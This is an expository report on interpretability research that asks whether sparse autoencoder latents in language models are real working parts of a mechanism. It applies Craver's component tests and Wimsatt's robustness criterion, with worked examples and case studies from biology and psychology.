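# Robustness criteria for treating sparse autoencoder features as real parts of a mechanism

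## Sparse autoencoders and the parts of a mechanism

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, use SAEs mostly on large language models. They look at the texts that activate a dictionary entry, name the entry, and often go on to treat it as a working part of the model. This report is about whether the evidence supports that last step. Philosophers of biology have worked on a version of this problem for decades, because a cell or a brain can also be divided in many ways, and only some of those divisions show how it works.

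### Activations, neurons and superposition

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The state of the computation at each layer is a list of numbers called activations. In GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the main channel between layers (the residual stream) carries 768 numbers for each word or word fragment. These numbers form a vector, which represents a point in a 768-dimensional space or, equivalently, an arrow from the origin to that point, with a direction and a length.

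The neuron, which supplies one number in such a list, is the obvious candidate for a part, but many neurons in larger networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that early work on image classifiers encouraged treating neurons as parts, because some seemed to encode a single visual attribute, such as red or a vertical edge. Rabiza (2026) adds in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that a neuron's arithmetic, though simple, does not show by itself what the neuron contributes to the behavior of the whole network.

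A popular explanation is superposition, a hypothesis that Williams and colleagues credit to work by Elhage and others in 2022. It holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, with the directions almost but not exactly perpendicular. For example, a layer with two neurons could store three features in directions 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). The first neuron then responds to all three features, so nobody could tell what it stood for by watching it alone. Suppose a later layer reads each feature by measuring how far the activation points along that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative readings leaves the right answer. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, they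 interfere, and each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once. A 768-dimensional space has only 768 exactly perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, so it has much more room for features than a plane.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove the superposition hypothesis, because a network with no more features than neurons would also have them if its feature directions did not line up with its neurons. SAE designers still generally assume superposition, so they usually give the dictionary many more entries than the layer has neurons.

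### How the autoencoder works

An SAE receives an activation vector x and outputs an approximation of it, x̂. In between, it represents the vector as a longer list of numbers, f, in which nearly every number is zero. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form, which in simplified symbols is:

f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

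The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix E is a direction in activation space. The SAE measures how far x points along that row and adds an offset from b, and the function σ then sets negative or small results to zero. This gives f, which has one number for each dictionary entry. The researcher chooses the number of entries, called the dictionary size, in advance. The second line is the decoder. The SAE multiplies each column of D, called a decoder direction, by the matching number in f, then adds the results and a constant vector c to get the reconstruction.

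A latent is one entry of the dictionary, made up of an encoder row and a decoder direction. The encoder row determines when the latent is active and how strongly, and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c so as to lower a loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes codes that use many latents, and the constant λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the reconstruction error. Some versions add an auxiliary term that revives latents that have stopped activating. A standard SAE trains on the activations alone, and its loss has no term for what the larger network then does with x.

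The main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity, as Leask and colleagues explain in an appendix:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and penalizes the sum of the activations. The sum stands in for the number of active latents, because a plain count gives training no slope to follow. One side effect is that the penalty presses every activation toward zero and so worsens the reconstruction. Another is that the SAE could escape the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate, so designers fix each direction at length one.
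- TopK keeps the k largest activations for each input and zeroes the rest. It needs no sparsity penalty, but every input gets the same budget however simple or complicated it is. A relative, BatchTopK, spreads the budget over a batch of inputs during training.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes any value below it. Its loss does penalize the count of active latents, and an approximation supplies the missing slope.

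Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using 300 million tokens of web text, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents. An input activated between 35 and 44 latents on average, so the largest SAE used fewer than one in two thousand of its latents at a time. Replacing the original activations with that SAE's reconstruction harmed GPT-2's predictions only 2 percent as much as setting those activations to zero. This is good evidence that the code preserves most of the information GPT-2 uses, but much weaker evidence that the latents are the units in which GPT-2 uses it.

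### A latent and the feature it stands for

Researchers find out what a latent responds to by reading the passages that activate it most, or by having a language model read them and write a description. One latent in the GPT-2 dictionaries, for instance, activates on the phrase "make sure". This doesn't by itself show that GPT-2 has a "make sure" feature. Much of the literature uses "latent" and "feature" as synonyms, but Leask and colleagues distinguish them in their glossary, where a latent is something the SAE has learned.

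The distinction between latents and features matters because the SAE is not part of the network under study. A latent is a row and a column of numbers in another network that researchers trained afterward. From here on, "feature" means the property or variable that the latent is supposed to stand for in the original network. Williams and colleagues resolve a second ambiguity with two terms from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the internal state that carries information, such as a direction in activation space. The content is what that state is about, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. A description of a latent's top examples suggests a content, but it does not establish that the network has a vehicle for that content or that the vehicle lies along the latent's decoder direction. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Unstable Features,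 Reproducible Subspaces* that a feature that looks interpretable may not reappear in another training run.

### Two codes for one activation

An SAE can produce latents that do not match the network's own variables because different combinations of latents can reconstruct the same activation exactly. Suppose a dictionary has three decoder directions of length one, (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.707, 0.707), and the network's activation is (1, 1). The two axis latents reconstruct it with a value of 1 each. The diagonal latent reconstructs it alone with a value of 1.414. Mixtures also work, such as 0.5 on each axis latent and 0.707 on the diagonal.

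The reconstruction error is zero in every case, so it cannot distinguish the codes. Putting the reconstruction back into the network cannot distinguish them either, because the network would receive the same vector (1, 1) each time. The sparsity term does differ, and it is lowest for the diagonal code under both an L1 penalty and a count of active latents. With the L1 penalty, the term is 2λ for the axis code, 1.707λ for the even mixture and 1.414λ for the diagonal code. If it counts active latents instead, the values are 2λ, 3λ and λ. TopK with k = 1 also leaves the diagonal as the only exact code, whereas k = 2 permits the axis pair as well.

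Two networks could both produce this activation. In one, later neurons read the two coordinates separately and do different things with them. In the other, a single later neuron reads along the diagonal. So (1, 1) represents two variables in the first network and one in the second. If the networks' activations at this layer match on all inputs, a standard SAE would train on identical data in both cases and, from the same starting weights, learn the same dictionary. That dictionary would list the wrong variables for at least one of the networks.

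Leask and colleagues describe a more realistic version. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE may learn six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE has room for nine latents, one for each combination, so it can represent a blue square with only one. The combined latents lower the sparsity penalty even if color and shape are independent in the network.

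The data and the dictionary size also affect which latents a sparse autoencoder learns. In the plane, suppose the activations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in equal numbers. With two latents, the axis directions reconstruct all three activations exactly, with a total L1 penalty of 4λ. Adding the diagonal as a third latent reduces the total to 3.414λ without improving the reconstruction. If the data contained only (1, 1), the diagonal alone would be enough. The network's computation is the same in each case. Large dictionaries also produce a related effect called feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace one broad latent.

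### What counts as a part

When researchers call a feature a component of a network, they borrow an idea with a long philosophical history. Its present form comes from the "new mechanists", philosophers of science who, from the 1990s on, based their account of explanation on biology and neuroscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many of them accept. A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for that phenomenon. The mechanism's boundaries depend on what is relevant to the phenomenon. The parts need not sit in one place, so being spread over hundreds of neurons does not by itself disqualify a feature.

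In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall uses a neuron in the brain to show what can go wrong. A neuron releases chemical transmitters at one end when transmitters from other cells reach it at the other. The textbook explanation is in terms of membranes, channels and ions. Transmitter molecules bind to channels, the channels open, and sodium rushes in. The resulting change in voltage opens further channels along the cell until calcium enters at the far end and small sacs release the transmitters they hold.

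Franklin-Hall then offers a rival explanation that divides the neuron into four equal chunks. Incoming transmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on to the fourth, which releases transmitter. The account is true and puts the causes in the right order, but it explains almost nothing because quarter-neurons are slices rather than parts. Carl Craver, one of the leading new mechanists, distinguishes components from mere pieces, which any way of cutting up a system will produce.

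The new mechanists have proposed several conditions that parts meet and slices do not. One, which goes back to Herbert Simon, is that the interactions inside a part are stronger than those between parts. Stuart Glennan proposed the more demanding condition that it should be possible in principle to take a part out of the mechanism and study its properties elsewhere. According to the encyclopedia entry, this is too strong for some short-lived parts in biochemistry. An SAE feature might not meet it either, because it exists only as a pattern in a network's activity.

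A coarse description of a mechanism can still be correct. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (Weiskopf, 2020) gives the example of the hippocampus, which neuroscientists can describe as three regions or as a much finer arrangement of cell types and layers. The serious errors are including an element that corresponds to nothing real and omitting a real one. A broad latent and a narrow latent may therefore both correspond to real parts. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that a network has one true decomposition, independent of what researchers want to explain. Even if the decomposition depends on their purpose, not every piece they pick out is a real part.

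### Craver's tests for real components

Excellent reconstruction is little evidence that an SAE's features are real parts of a mechanism, and a very similar problem arose in neuroscience. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduce the electrical pulse of a nerve cell in fine detail. One term can naturally be read as describing three "activation" particles and one "inactivation" particle that move within the cell membrane and control the flow of sodium. Craver stresses in *When mechanistic models explain* that Hodgkin and Huxley refused to infer from the fit that these particles exist. They wrote that equations of a very different form would have fitted as well, and that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism".

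Craver calls a model of this kind a how-possibly model because it describes parts that could produce the phenomenon, whereas a how-actually model describes the parts that do. Weiskopf takes the difference to be a matter of evidence. A model, in this view, moves from how-possibly toward how-actually as support for it accumulates, so nobody can tell where it stands by inspecting the model alone.

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver gives four criteria for a real component, which Franklin-Hall quotes. A real component has a "stable cluster of properties", can be detected with "causally and theoretically independent devices", can be manipulated to change other things, and is "physiologically plausible". *When mechanistic models explain*, which Craver wrote while the book was forthcoming, gives the same four criteria and adds relevance to the phenomenon. The book treats relevance as "mutual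 manipulability", meaning that changing the component can change the behavior of the whole, and activating the whole can change what the component does.

Craver's example is the sodium channel, which was at first a conjecture that senior biophysicists distrusted and later became established as a part of the cell. The right-hand column below shows how each test applies to SAEs.

| Test | Sodium channels | What a latent would need |
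|---|---|---|
| Stability | Researchers sequenced the channels, worked out their structure and described how they respond to voltage | The feature keeps the same triggers and effects from one context to another |
| Robustness | Electrical recording, X-ray crystallography and electron microscopy all reveal them | Methods that rest on different assumptions find the same feature |
| Manipulability | Acting on the channels alters the membrane voltage and opens potassium channels | A change to the feature changes later activity in the network |
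| Plausibility | The channels exist in cells under normal conditions | The feature occurs on ordinary inputs, and not only in contrived experiments |
| Relevance | A toxin that blocks them prevents the pulse | Removing the feature changes the behavior that researchers want to explain |

Franklin-Hall accepts that real parts must meet these conditions but denies that the conditions exclude bad parts. Quarter-neurons meet them, since standard instruments can measure their properties, an experimenter can stimulate one and affect the next, they exist in healthy cells, and the properties that matter for the neuron's behavior are about as stable as the behavior itself. The objection applies even more strongly to robustness. An electron micrograph records roughly how dense the material is at each point, but the scientist supplies the boundaries between parts.

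The diagonal latent shows that the objection applies to SAEs. In the network that reads its two coordinates separately, pushing the activation along the diagonal raises both coordinates and changes what the network does next. The latent therefore passes the manipulability test, even though the network never uses the diagonal as a unit. If some behavior depends on both coordinates, the latent also passes the relevance test.

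SAEs do have one advantage over the microscope. An SAE outputs a list of units, whereas a micrograph still has to be divided into parts. When two SAEs agree, they therefore agree about where the boundaries lie, which Franklin-Hall says a micrograph cannot show. But they may agree only because they share a sparsity penalty that favors the same boundaries. William Wimsatt, the philosopher from whom Craver took the robustness test, held that agreement between methods can be trusted only if the methods are independent. So for any given latent, we need to ask whether it corresponds to a part that the network itself uses or is a product of the dictionary, the objective and the data.

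## Wimsatt's robustness criterion and how it can mislead

Wimsatt took the idea of robustness from the biologist Richard Levins, who was modeling animal populations in the 1960s. Levins knew his models were partly false because each required simplifying assumptions, so he recommended treating the same problem with several models that simplified it in different ways. A result that followed from all of them probably did not depend on any one simplification. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), Wimsatt extended the idea from mathematical results to objects, properties and measurements.

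### The criterion

Wimsatt describes robustness analysis as four procedures:

1. Study a variety of independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something.
2. Look for what stays the same across their results.
3. Find out how widely the agreement holds and which conditions it depends on.
4. Explain the cases in which it fails.

Researchers can easily stop after the second procedure and report only whether the methods agree. Suppose one SAE represents part of a network's activity with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while a retrained SAE uses (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). The two dictionaries share no direction, but each pair spans the same plane, so only the plane is robust to retraining.

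Failures of agreement also need an explanation, because a method can miss something real. Wimsatt gives the example of spacecraft pictures of Mars, which scientists combined to remove random noise and bring out whatever stayed in the same place. This sharpened the surface of Mars but erased its moon Deimos, which was never in the same place twice. The scientists knew that Deimos was there and adjusted the program to recover it. Nobody has a list of a language model's real features to check against, so when a latent fails to reappear, the feature may be unreal or the method may be bad at finding it.

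In *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994), Wimsatt defines a thing as robust if we can access it in several independent ways, such as detecting, measuring, deriving, defining or producing it. These range from passive observation to mathematical proof, whereas the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a narrower criterion that counts only experimental manipulation. Wimsatt wanted a standard like the one working scientists use when they ask whether a result is real or an artifact of their equipment. He did not think that this standard, or any other, could give certainty.

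### Boundaries that coincide

The psychologist Donald Campbell, another of Wimsatt's main influences, applied the same reasoning to the boundaries of objects. The edge we see on a table roughly coincides with the edge we feel. An illusion usually fails this check. A mirage, for example, has a visible edge but nothing to touch. Wimsatt adds that we can find the same edge with different tests because many of an object's properties change at its boundary.

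Campbell's version of the criterion helps exclude Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons. An instrument can measure the properties of a quarter-neuron, but nothing changes sharply a quarter of the way along the cell. Several instruments that detect sharp changes would therefore find the cell membrane but not the edges of the quarters. For an SAE latent, the closest thing to a boundary is the division between inputs that activate it and inputs that do not, together with the direction that separates it from its neighbors. Two methods support treating a latent as a unit only if the boundaries they give it nearly coincide. Even then, Wimsatt warns that different criteria can divide a system with clear outer boundaries into very different parts.

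Campbell thought that researchers could identify social groups in this way too, and Wimsatt illustrates the point with Martha McClintock's 1971 study, which followed the menstrual cycles of 135 women in college dormitories. According to Wimsatt, the cycles began with random timing and different lengths, and after several months they had synchronized into 17 groups, each made up of the women who spent most time together. An investigator could therefore identify a group's members from the dates of the women's cycles or from a chart of their friendships, and Wimsatt concluded that the groups were "multiply detectable".

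McClintock's finding did not hold up. In 2006 Zhengwei Yang and Jeffrey Schank reported that the menstrual cycles of 186 women who had lived in dormitories in China for over a year had not synchronized. They also reexamined McClintock's study and found no more synchrony than chance would produce. Cycles of varying length drift together and apart, so friends who compare dates will sometimes notice them converging. The friendships were presumably real, but if the dates carried no information about them, there was only one way to detect Wimsatt's groups.

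The same mistake is possible with SAEs. Two dictionaries with tens of thousands of latents each will contain some pairs that look alike by chance, because every latent has so many possible partners. Researchers need to know how much agreement to expect by chance before they count any of it as evidence.

### Why agreement is evidence

Wimsatt's main argument for robustness comes from reliability theory, the statistical study of how systems of fallible components fail. It starts by contrasting a chain of reasoning with a set of parallel checks. Suppose each step in a chain goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A chain of m steps is sound only if every step is, so the probability that it is sound is (1 − p)^m. A chain of 100 steps that are each 99 percent reliable is sound only 37 percent of the time.

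Parallel checks become more reliable as their number grows. If m methods each err with probability p, and their errors are independent, then the probability that all of them err is

P(all err) = p × p × … × p = p^m

If four methods are each wrong 30 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that all four are wrong is 0.3^4 = 0.0081, or less than 1 percent. Agreement among several mediocre methods can therefore support a firm conclusion.

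Multiplying the probabilities in this way is legitimate only if the errors are independent. Suppose instead that the four methods share an assumption that is false in 20 percent of cases, and that all four err whenever it is false. In the remaining 80 percent of cases, each method errs independently with probability 0.125. The total error rate of each method is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3

This is the same as before, so nobody could discover the problem by measuring the methods' error rates one at a time. But the probability that all four err together is now

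0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125^4 ≈ 0.2002

That is about 25 times as high as under independence. More methods with the same weakness would never bring it below 0.2.

A researcher who sees several methods agree wants to know how likely their shared answer is to be wrong, which depends partly on how plausible the answer was beforehand. Suppose half of the candidate features are real, and each method gives a yes or no verdict on whether a candidate is real and is equally likely to err on real and unreal ones. The probability that a unanimous "yes" is wrong is then P(all err) divided by the sum of P(all err) and P(all right).

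| Number of methods that agree | Chance of error if their failures are independent | Chance of error if they share the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 25.8% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 29.9% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 48.7% |

With the shared fault, agreement among four methods is hardly more trustworthy than the result of one, and agreement among ten is much less trustworthy than the result of one. When the shared assumption is true, ten methods that each have a 12.5 percent chance of error are all correct only 26 percent of the time, but when it is false, they always agree on the wrong answer. Perfect agreement among many imperfect methods can therefore indicate a shared fault.

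### Three cases of false robustness

Wimsatt uses the term "pseudo-robustness" for agreement that comes from a shared assumption or bias. He thinks such cases are uncommon but not truly rare, and that good investigators can miss them for a long time.

Wimsatt's most detailed case concerns group selection, the idea that evolution can favor a trait because groups that have it outlast or outreproduce other groups. By the late 1970s, most leading evolutionary theorists thought it hardly ever mattered. Twelve mathematical models seemed to support them, since almost all predicted that group selection would have significant effects only under conditions that are rare in nature. The biologist Michael Wade then tested group selection on flour beetles in the laboratory and found that it was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction under a wide range of conditions.

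Wade went back to the models to find out why they had failed. Most of their simplifying assumptions differed, as Levins had recommended, but every model made at least three of the same five assumptions, and five models made all of them. Wimsatt reports that all five were biologically unrealistic and that each one alone made group selection look weaker. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although differences in reproduction affect the intensity of selection far more. Another amounted to random mating across the whole population, which removes the differences between groups that selection would have to act on.

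The modelers had not set out to reach this result, and some were sympathetic to group selection. Wimsatt blames their shared habit of seeing a group as a mere collection of individuals, which made simplifications that would have looked strange for an organism look harmless for a group. The main SAE designs, ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU, also share assumptions. They make the code sparse in different ways, but all assume that a sparse code is the right one and that each feature adds a fixed direction to the activation. If either assumption is wrong for some network, agreement among the three designs could be as misleading as agreement among the twelve models.

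IQ tests show that two instruments may not be independent even when they have no visible part in common. Psychologists cited the agreement between different tests as evidence that the tests measured something real. But as Wimsatt notes, test designers had used agreement with older tests as a criterion for choosing questions for the newer ones. Two tests could therefore share no questions and still agree by construction. An interpretability researcher would make the same mistake by adjusting a new method until it recovered familiar SAE latents and then citing the match as independent confirmation.

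The third case is the mesosome, a structure that biologists saw in electron micrographs of bacteria and took to be a new organelle. It appeared under several methods of preparing the samples, but biologists now widely regard it as an artifact, a fold that forms in the cell membrane when preparation damages the membrane and makes material inside the cell contract.

Philosophers disagree about whether the robustness criterion failed in the case of the mesosome. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that biologists had observed the mesosome in several ways and had still been wrong. They rejected it partly because its size and number changed with the preparation method in ways that made no sense for a part of a cell. Sylvia Culp followed the dispute over a longer period and drew the opposite conclusion. On her account, support for the mesosome as a natural structure stopped accumulating, while independent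 evidence that preparation produced it continued to grow. By the mid-1980s biologists knew many ways to make mesosomes appear or disappear. Wimsatt accepts Culp's conclusion and also treats the variation in size and number as evidence that the mesosome was not robust.

In Soler, Trizio and colleagues' *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (2012), the philosopher Jacob Stegenga agrees with Rasmussen at least that several kinds of evidence can support the same false conclusion. Culp's history is compatible with that. The early agreement misled biologists because the preparation methods damaged cells in similar ways. Biologists discovered the error by varying the methods more widely and asking what the structure depended on. Wimsatt's third and fourth procedures require this, but a biologist who applied only the first two in the early years could reasonably have believed that mesosomes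 were real.

### Belief by degrees

Wimsatt calls robustness a criterion for what is real, but robustness comes in degrees and changes with time, whereas most philosophers think that a thing either exists or does not. Scientists can detect electrons in far more ways today than in 1900, but electrons have not become more real. Eronen solves this problem in *Robustness and Reality* (2015) by treating robustness as a source of justification for belief. A scientific community is justified in believing that a thing is real to the degree that the thing is robust, given what that community can do at the time.

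Eronen also revises the list of means of access. He removes "definable", because biologists' many definitions of a gene pick out different categories and give no evidence that any of them is real. He adds "explanatory", so that a thing gains some support from its role in successful explanations. No item on the list is necessary. Astronomers cannot produce a supernova, for example, but they can detect and measure one in several ways. A new type of access probably adds more support than another example of the same type. Each method must also be minimally reliable, since agreement among methods that are usually wrong would provide no support.

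Robustness is not necessary for justified belief in his account, let alone for existence. Eronen gives the example of two neuroscientists, Horace Barlow and William Levick, who recorded from cells in the cat retina in the 1960s. Among hundreds of cells, they found three that responded slowly and in proportion to the overall level of light. They named these cells "luminance units" but admitted that it was risky to treat three cells as a distinct type. Decades later, other researchers discovered what was very probably the same type of cell, a rare class that contains its own light-sensitive pigment and makes up about 1 to 3 percent of the cells in its layer of the retina. Researchers can now detect these cells by staining for the pigment, by several kinds of electrical recording and by removing genes, and the cells help to explain how the body clock follows daylight.

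Barlow and Levick were right to be cautious, even though the cells did exist. The same caution applies to an SAE latent that appears in only one training run. Its instability is a reason to withhold belief, but it does not prove that the network lacks the feature, especially if the feature is rare.

Eronen distinguishes this kind of robustness from Levins's, which involves deriving the same result from several models. Such derivations may show that the result does not depend on a particular simplification, but philosophers who debate the method agree that they cannot establish what exists without some empirical support. The distinction matters for SAEs because an SAE is both a model with built-in assumptions and an instrument that researchers apply to real activations. When two SAEs agree, this may be partly because of the activations and partly because of the assumptions.

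Khalili (2023), in *A Dialogue among Recent Views of Entity Realism*, adds a condition that addresses this problem. We may take a property to be real insofar as it is the only thing we can infer from the evidence from independent methods. If two SAEs' shared sparsity penalty could explain their agreement equally well, the evidence would not meet this condition.

### How to judge independence

The independence of methods depends on whether their errors are related, not on whether their results are. As Eronen points out, a mercury thermometer and a radiation thermometer give closely related readings because both respond to the temperature. Methods that rely on different materials, assumptions or theories have what Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call ontic independence, which they contrast with probabilistic independence. They argue that ontic independence is not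 enough, because ontically independent pieces of evidence can support a hypothesis less together than they do separately. The ten methods in the table above show how this is possible, since their unanimous verdict is less reliable than the verdict of one.

Stegenga's chapter in the 2012 volume considers a more practical test. Methods always share some assumptions, but they should not share the doubtful ones. His example is two ways to study a drug. A randomized trial assigns patients to the drug or a comparison group by chance, and the main worry is that its patients may not resemble the wider population. A case-control study compares people with and without some outcome, and the main worry is that the two groups may differ in other ways. If both studies find the same effect, neither problem explains the agreement.

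He doubts that anyone can turn this test into a general rule, because somebody has to decide which assumptions are doubtful. An eyewitness report and an electron micrograph both depend on an honest and capable person, but we usually worry about this only with the eyewitness. The doubtful assumptions are easier to name for SAEs, and include the sparsity objective, the dictionary size and the idea that features correspond to single directions. A second method that makes these same three assumptions gives little protection if they are wrong, even if its code looks very different.

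Some philosophers have tried looking for rival explanations instead of independence. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Schupbach finds the standard probabilistic accounts unsatisfactory and argues that a new test adds relevant diversity when it can rule out a competing explanation of the earlier results. On this view, researchers don't need to measure how different two methods are in general. If the rival explanation for a recurring latent is the sparsity penalty, the most useful new method is one without that penalty. The question remains open, and Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account has limits when applied to agreement among models.

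### Two objections to relying on agreement

Robert Hudson rejects robustness reasoning altogether in his book *Seeing Things*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that the notion of independence is unclear and that scientists should rely on their single most reliable method. If one method is reliable and another is not, he sees no reason for the unreliable one to affect our confidence. He examines four episodes from twentieth-century science, including the mesosome case, and concludes that the scientists involved did not reason from robustness.

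The review replies to Hudson with a formal argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober, which shows that two minimally reliable witnesses who agree provide stronger evidence than either does alone, provided that their reports are independent given the truth of the matter. According to the review, Hudson's objection to this argument works only if a witness's report is independent of itself, which it is not. The review also argues that Hudson's advice works badly when no method is clearly best. Suppose one small randomized trial finds that a drug lowers the risk of death by 2 percent, while ten large case-control studies find that it raises the risk by 1 percent. Even if randomized trials are the better method in general, a doctor should not ignore the ten studies.

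Interpretability researchers are even less able to follow Hudson, because no method is known to identify a large language model's true features, so none can serve as the standard. But he also recommends what he calls targeted testing, in which scientists look for independent evidence that bears on one specific doubt. That advice is sound whether or not it counts as an alternative to robustness, and it is close to what Schupbach recommends.

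Stegenga's main complaint is that evidence usually conflicts, and that robustness offers no guidance when it does. His chapter describes a dispute over how influenza spreads. Clinicians tended to think that it spreads by close contact, because outbreaks rarely spread over long distances and nurses seldom catch it without close contact with a patient. Virologists and occupational health experts thought that it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models, some animal experiments and an outbreak on a grounded aircraft. Having more kinds of evidence caused the disagreement instead of settling the question. Scientists would need a principled way to combine results that differ in quality and relevance, and Stegenga thinks that they have only crude ones.

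Wimsatt's fourth procedure is a partial answer because it calls for disagreements to be explained. The biologists who studied mesosomes learned the most from the preparations that did not produce them. But finding an explanation may take years, and researchers have to decide how much to believe in the meantime. SAE researchers face the same difficulty whenever a latent passes one test and fails another. Counting the passes would not help much, because passing a weak test may provide almost no evidence.

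### Repeating a test and using a different one

Psychologists had terms for this problem long before Wimsatt wrote. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is agreement between two measurements of the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, such as giving the same questionnaire twice. Validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible. The two lie on a continuum, because methods can be more or less alike. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable in this sense, but weighing yourself on it again will never reveal the error.

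Campbell and Fiske call agreement between different methods convergent validation, but they don't consider it enough. They also require discriminant validation, in which a test must not agree too closely with tests of other things. Every test score reflects both the trait and the method, so two tests of different traits may agree because they use the same method. To separate the two influences, researchers need to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

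One of their examples is a 1937 study that measured two drives, hunger and thirst, in laboratory animals, using both an activity wheel and an obstruction box. Hunger in the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger in the box, but 0.87 with *thirst* in the wheel, about as high as the correlation between repeated measurements of the same drive. The wheel scores therefore reflected the wheel at least as much as the drive. Someone who knew only that the hunger scores were repeatable could easily have missed this.

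The same comparison is possible with latents. Suppose researchers find a "blue" latent and a "square" latent in an SAE, then look for both features with a different method. The two versions of "blue" should match each other much better than either matches "square". If everything matches everything else, the agreement does not identify any particular feature. A test that nearly every latent passes has the same defect, even if the high pass rate seems to suggest that the dictionary is good.

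Researchers often cited this framework but seldom used it. About twenty years after it appeared, Fiske reviewed more than 2,000 papers that cited it, and the results were disappointing. In the 2012 volume, Wimsatt recalls asking Fiske whether the main obstacle had been separating the thing under study from the tools of analysis, and Fiske agreed. That separation is very hard for SAEs because a latent is a component of the tool.

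### What researchers can vary for an SAE feature

Researchers can check a feature by varying how they find it in many ways. The ratings below are rough judgments, based mainly on which doubtful assumptions each change leaves in place. Retraining with a new seed is close to a test of what Campbell and Fiske call reliability, while using a method with a different objective is closer to a test of validity.

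| What changes | What usually stays the same | What the change can expose | How independent it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Data, network, objective and dictionary size | A latent that depends on the starting weights | Very low |
| Dictionary size | Data, network and objective | A latent that exists only at the chosen size | Low |
| Data | Network and objective | A latent that reflects one sample of text | Low to moderate |
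| Network | Objective, and often similar training text | A latent that reflects the peculiarities of one network | Moderate, though a real feature of one network may be absent from another |
| Method | Data and network | A latent that the SAE's objective creates | Low if the new method also rewards sparsity, higher if it does not |
| Intervention | Often the decoder direction from the same SAE | A latent whose direction has no effect on the network | High for whether the direction matters, low for whether it is a separate unit |

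## Retraining with a different random seed

A training run starts from random weights, and a number called the random seed determines which ones. An SAE's loss has many local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change can improve. Two runs with different seeds may settle in different minima and produce different dictionaries, even if the network, the data and everything else are the same. A latent that appears from only one set of starting weights may therefore depend more on those weights than on the network.

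### Matching latents between runs

Researchers have to decide which latents in two SAEs correspond before they can count how many agree. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the first latent of one SAE need not correspond to the first latent of another. Swapping two encoder rows along with their decoder directions renumbers the latents but leaves the SAE's output unchanged.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. A simpler rule, maximum cosine similarity, matches each latent to its closest counterpart, so several latents can share the same one.

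Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.3 with B2, while A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. The simpler rule matches both A1 and A2 to B1, for an average similarity of 0.85. The Hungarian algorithm can use B1 only once, so it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.3 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1. Its average is 0.55. Such conflicts seem to be rare in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share of matches from both rules. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 98 percent of the latents matched by at least one rule were matched by both.

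Most studies count two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, meaning their directions are at most about 46 degrees apart. EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, explained the choice in a blog post. The threshold excludes over 99 percent of the latents that have different partners when matched by encoder row and by decoder direction. It also makes chance matches very unlikely in a large network. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given latent would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

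The threshold is still lenient enough that a latent that blends two features equally would count as a match for either of them. For example, the diagonal direction (0.707, 0.707) has a similarity of 0.707 with each of the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1).

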